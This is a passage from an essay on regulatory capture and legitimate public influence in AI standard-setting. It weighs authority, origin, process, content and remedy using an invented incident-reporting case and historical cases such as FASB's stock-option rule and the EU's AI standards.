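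Carpenter and Moss also distinguish the entry barriers that worried Stigler from "corrosive capture," in which companies make a rule or its enforcement weaker than the law intended or the public interest requires. Most complaints about AI standards are about corrosive capture. The two kinds of complaint need different evidence. High costs for small developers would support a complaint about entry barriers, but would do little to show whether a safety test had become too easy.

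The standard of evidence for capture is demanding. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board's regulation of American airlines probably comes closest to meeting it, but even there they find it hard to prove the industry's own action.

Such a strict standard of proof can reward secrecy. Büthe and Mattli turned to surveys and interviews because international standards bodies have only minimal record-keeping requirements. If a committee keeps no minutes, an accusation against its members is almost impossible to prove. Strong evidence is a reasonable requirement for accusing a company of capture, but a public body should not need it to publish minutes or add a comment period, since these changes are worth making even if nobody has done anything wrong.

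### An invented case about a reporting deadline

Suppose a private committee's standard gives AI developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and a federal agency asks the committee to cut this to 72 hours. The agency is legally responsible for warning other companies about such incidents. It publishes its request with figures from the previous year, when the same fault struck a second company between day 4 and day 14 in 18 of 40 incidents. In those 18 cases, a report within 72 hours could have let the agency warn the second company in time, while a report on day 15 would have come too late.

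The committee has 30 voting members: 10 from developers, 10 from companies that use AI, and 10 from universities, consumer groups and public bodies. It takes comments for 60 days. Several developers point out that early reports are often incomplete, so the committee adds a requirement for a fuller follow-up report on day 15. It approves the change by 23 votes to 7, and anyone affected can appeal to an outside panel. This is legitimate public influence, because the developers improved the text by taking part, and the seven votes against do not make the process less legitimate.

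**Who asked.** Suppose that the three largest developers wrote the request and the agency signed it. They already have staff on call around the clock, but each smaller developer would have to spend $400,000 a year to match them. The agency should have disclosed who wrote the request, and the committee should check whether a longer deadline would work as well. If the fault spread on day 4 or 5 in 12 of the 18 incidents, a five-day deadline could have helped in only the other 6, so the 72-hour deadline is justified even though it suits the companies that proposed it. If the fault spread that early in only one incident, a five-day deadline would do almost as much good. The 72-hour deadline would then mainly burden smaller rivals, and it would be reasonable to suspect capture.

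**Whether the request was published.** In a variant of the case where the agency wrote its own request, an official makes the request by telephone, and the committee adopts the 72-hour deadline at its next meeting without giving reasons. The deadline protects the public just as well, but nobody outside can check the figure of 18, and the developers who would have suggested a follow-up report never hear about the proposal. The process is defective, though the content is probably sound. The agency could repair most of the damage by publishing its request and asking the committee to take comments before the deadline takes effect.

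**Whether refusal was punished.** Here the request is public again, but the agency warns that it will delay unrelated export licences for the members' companies if the committee refuses. The intervention is now illegitimate, even though the deadline would still help the public, because the agency would be using its power over exports to obtain something that export law does not cover. It could legitimately have said that it would propose its own 72-hour rule if the committee refused, assuming it had the authority to make one. Both statements put pressure on the committee, but a proposed rule would have to go through public comment and could be reviewed in court.

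**Whether the deadline became longer or shorter.** Suppose the standard requires a report within 72 hours, and the agency asks to extend the deadline to 15 days because its four analysts cannot keep up. The public could lose 18 timely warnings a year. The request fails on content unless the agency can show that it could not have used the earlier reports, but it is not capture, because no company asked for it. Hiring more analysts would be better.

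Some of these facts matter more together. If developers had privately asked for the longer deadline, the incident figures would show what the public stood to lose, the two editions of the standard would show the shift, and dated emails could show the developers' part in it. Someone alleging capture would then have most of the evidence that Carpenter and Moss require.

### The cases side by side

The table applies the five questions to the main cases. Under content, "rose" and "fell" refer to protection for the public.

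| Case | Authority | Origin | Process | Content | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel companies at NFPA, 1980 | No public body acted | Steel companies | Open to all, then packed | Overturned an expert panel's approval | Antitrust suit by a rival |
| Senate and stock options, 1994 | Could legislate, but the vote was not binding | Companies that granted options | Public vote, private advice from the SEC | Fell | No formal appeal for investors |
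| EU rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 | Clear | European Commission | Public reasons, closed committee papers | Rose | Formal objection by member states or Parliament to the cited standard |
| EU code of practice | Clear | AI Act, then requests from many sides | Public drafts, unequal access | Rose overall, fell between drafts on discrimination | No formal objection to the text |
| State laws on safety frameworks | Clear | Legislators and advocacy groups, using companies' own model | Legislative process | Rose modestly | Attorney general only |
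| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | None needed while voluntary | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Private so far | Not yet known | None reported |
| White House accord | No statute | Meta's chief executive | Private drafting | Rose slightly | None in the accord |
| Pentagon and Anthropic | To choose a supplier, not to bar contractors' other business | Defense Department | Private talks, then public orders | Would have fallen | Courts, with mixed results |

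A case's result on one criterion does not predict its result on another. Companies started both the stock-option campaign and the accord, but investors lost information through the campaign, while the public gained a little from the accord. The Commission had clear authority over both the standards and the code, yet it explained its rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 more openly than the AI Office handled the provider workshops. Adding up good and bad results would not help either, because an open comment period does not make an unlawful threat acceptable.

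The remedies have more in common. Where courts offered substantial help, a company that had lost sales or contracts brought the case. People put at risk by a weak standard have no comparable way to contest its wording in any of these cases, so it matters more that public bodies ask about a standard's content before it takes effect.

### When the answers conflict

FASB's retreat on stock options is the hardest case of public pressure that served industry. Congress wrote the securities laws of the 1930s to require "full and fair disclosure", which gives a reasonable account of the public interest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Private Ordering* also argues that the board's legitimacy depends on protecting investors. By this measure, letting companies leave a cost out of their earnings was a step backwards, even if they reported it in a note to the accounts. The companies' campaign is also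 well documented.

Carpenter and Moss define capture as a consistent or repeated shift, but this case involved only one rule. Mattli and Büthe (2005), in *Global Private Governance*, describe a longer pattern. Companies that disliked a 1976 rule on foreign currency pressed the board until it began work on a replacement. In 1990 they successfully lobbied against reappointing a board member. They also persuaded the trustees who oversaw the board to require a larger majority for new standards. In 1992 the trustees urged the board to drop the stock-option project. Mattli and Büthe count this as a success for business, although the board held out for two more years.

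Even so, Mattli and Büthe warn against concluding that business had simply captured the board. Business's influence depended on the political climate, which turned against it after Enron. Their evidence fits weak capture during the 1990s better than full capture or independence.

Pressure that serves the state is easier to recognise when officials want a product for themselves, as the Pentagon did, than when the pressure also suits some companies. Shortly before the White House accord, President Trump threatened AI developers with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development, according to Austin. He wanted the United States to win a technological race, but developers that did not want to slow down would also benefit if their more cautious rivals were unable to do so.

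The authority criterion is more useful here than the origin criterion, because officials and some companies may want the same thing for different reasons. A company that slows its own work generally breaks no law, so officials should not threaten to prosecute it. A joint slowdown by competitors raises a real antitrust problem, which officials could address by publishing the conditions under which they would allow one. Austin argues that the accord is less predictable than this, because it appears to approve the companies' safety meetings while leaving the administration free to threaten antitrust action over coordination it dislikes.

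The accord's closed process also produced a sound term, the outside audit. An outside audit is better than none, so rejecting it because of its origin would make the public worse off. But without seeing the drafts, outsiders should not assume that officials got the best terms available.

Secrecy did less harm in the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. The European committee's minutes are not public, but the Commission publicly explained why the text did not fit the AI Act, so critics could check its explanation against the law. When some of the process must stay private, the reasons are therefore the most useful part to publish.

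### Disagreement about the public interest

People disagree about what AI regulation should achieve, including the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed. If observers define the public interest by their own preferences, their findings of capture will also depend on those preferences. Carpenter and Moss therefore ask for an account of the public interest that others can challenge.

In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests a practical test that judges policy against statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed, and the courts have upheld if challenged. Under this test, capture means that special interests have shaped policy to advance the industry's interests instead of the statute's purpose. The test works well for the EU's high-risk standards because the AI Act names health, safety and fundamental rights as the things to protect. A committee member who thinks the act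 is too strict can argue for amending it, but cannot judge standards by that opinion.

A statute is a poor measure when an industry is suspected of having influenced the legislature, and Congress has passed no statute on most of frontier AI safety. Opinion polls can fill part of the gap. Austin cites one in which 86% of Americans said they would support independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. That is good evidence against an official's claim that the public wants speed above all. It cannot settle whether a developer should report an incident in three days or five, because hardly any respondents had considered that choice.

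An observer can also judge a case by more than one measure. The change to the stock-option rule looks bad for investors' information, but someone who cared most about jobs at young companies might defend it, so the verdict depends on what accounting standards are for. Such disagreements matter less to the verdict on the Pentagon's order to contractors, because even someone who thought Anthropic's limits were foolish could object to officials using a power they did not have.

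### Officials with interests of their own

A second objection is that public bodies are no more selfless than companies. Emil Michael assessed Anthropic as a security risk while negotiating its contract, and the FTC's chairman helps lead a task force that works with companies his agency is investigating. Officials may also want a quick agreement to announce, or a private body to take the blame. Mattli and Büthe found that avoiding blame is one reason governments delegate rule-making, particularly when any decision will anger some groups.

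An agency also can't always supervise a private body that knows more than it does. By the mid-1990s FASB had about 85 staff, while the SEC office that oversaw it had around 25. In 1997 a FASB board member earned $345,000 and the SEC's chief accountant earned $123,000. Some senior SEC staff were supervising people who had once been their bosses in private firms. Mattli and Büthe considered the SEC's threat to take over FASB's work empty.

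These facts are a good reason not to treat public influence as legitimate merely because it is public, but they don't justify leaving standards to companies, whose interests are at least as strong. The five questions apply to officials too. If an agency asks for a change that would make its own work easier, the agency is the origin of the request, and somebody without a stake should review it. Rules on authority limit what officials can threaten, and an outside appeal gives the target a way to resist. For the same reason, a compulsory levy for an AI standards body should not pass through the budget of an official whom the body may have to refuse. Some of the people Mattli and Büthe interviewed feared that FASB's new funding would bring it closer to government in this way.

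### Speed, expertise and wider participation

A third objection is that democratic accountability often slows standard-setting. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) makes this argument, and adds that the people with the deepest technical knowledge often have interests that diverge from the public's, while those best placed to represent society's values tend to lack that knowledge. The paper favours private standards for AI as the best option realistically available, and warns against rejecting them for falling short of an ideal that no institution meets.

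European experience supports them on speed. Before the EU began leaving technical detail to standards bodies, legislators wrote it into directives. Joerges, citing Schepel, reports that a directive on lawnmower noise took six years from the Commission's proposal to adoption, and one on aluminium gas cylinders took ten. AI testing methods that took that long would be useless by the time they were adopted.

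But the choice is seldom between a fast private committee and a decade of legislation. Publishing a request takes a day, and a 60-day comment period would have added little to European AI standards that were already more than a year late. Mueller and Yoo mainly draw their comparison with traditional government regulation, whereas most of the cases here combine public and private work. A public body can leave drafting to experts and still publish its request, disclose who asked for it and explain its final decision.

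A more serious problem than slowness is that participation can fail to help the people it is for. FASB published drafts, held hearings and opened its deliberations to the public, but industry groups still sent an average of 60% to 65% of the written responses to its proposals, and more than 80% on some projects. Mattli and Büthe found that investors, whom Congress had created the system to protect, played hardly any role. They conclude that an open comment period will do little by itself for a group that lacks technical expertise.

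They suggest more targeted measures, such as an independent source of information about the private body's work or a change in its funding. FASB tried another measure in 2002, when it began inviting mutual funds, banks, rating agencies and other readers of accounts to join an advisory council, which grew to about forty members and met the board twice a year. An AI committee could pay a few specialists to analyse drafts for consumer groups and unions, and give them access from the first outline. That would add expertise, and would probably take less time than reviewing hundreds of comments that arrive after the main decisions.

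The amount of process should also depend on what is at stake. Verbruggen proposes that courts judging a standards body's conduct weigh the size of the risk, the body's existing procedures, the cost of changing them, and the character and social benefit of its work. Public bodies could weigh similar factors before they intervene. A minor change of wording may need only a notice and a short comment period. A change to the test for whether a model can help build a biological weapon should involve independent experts and published reasons, with dangerous details removed. If an agency has emergency powers and cannot wait because a model is already breaking into computers, it can immediately require a temporary measure that expires after 90 days, and take comments before making it permanent.
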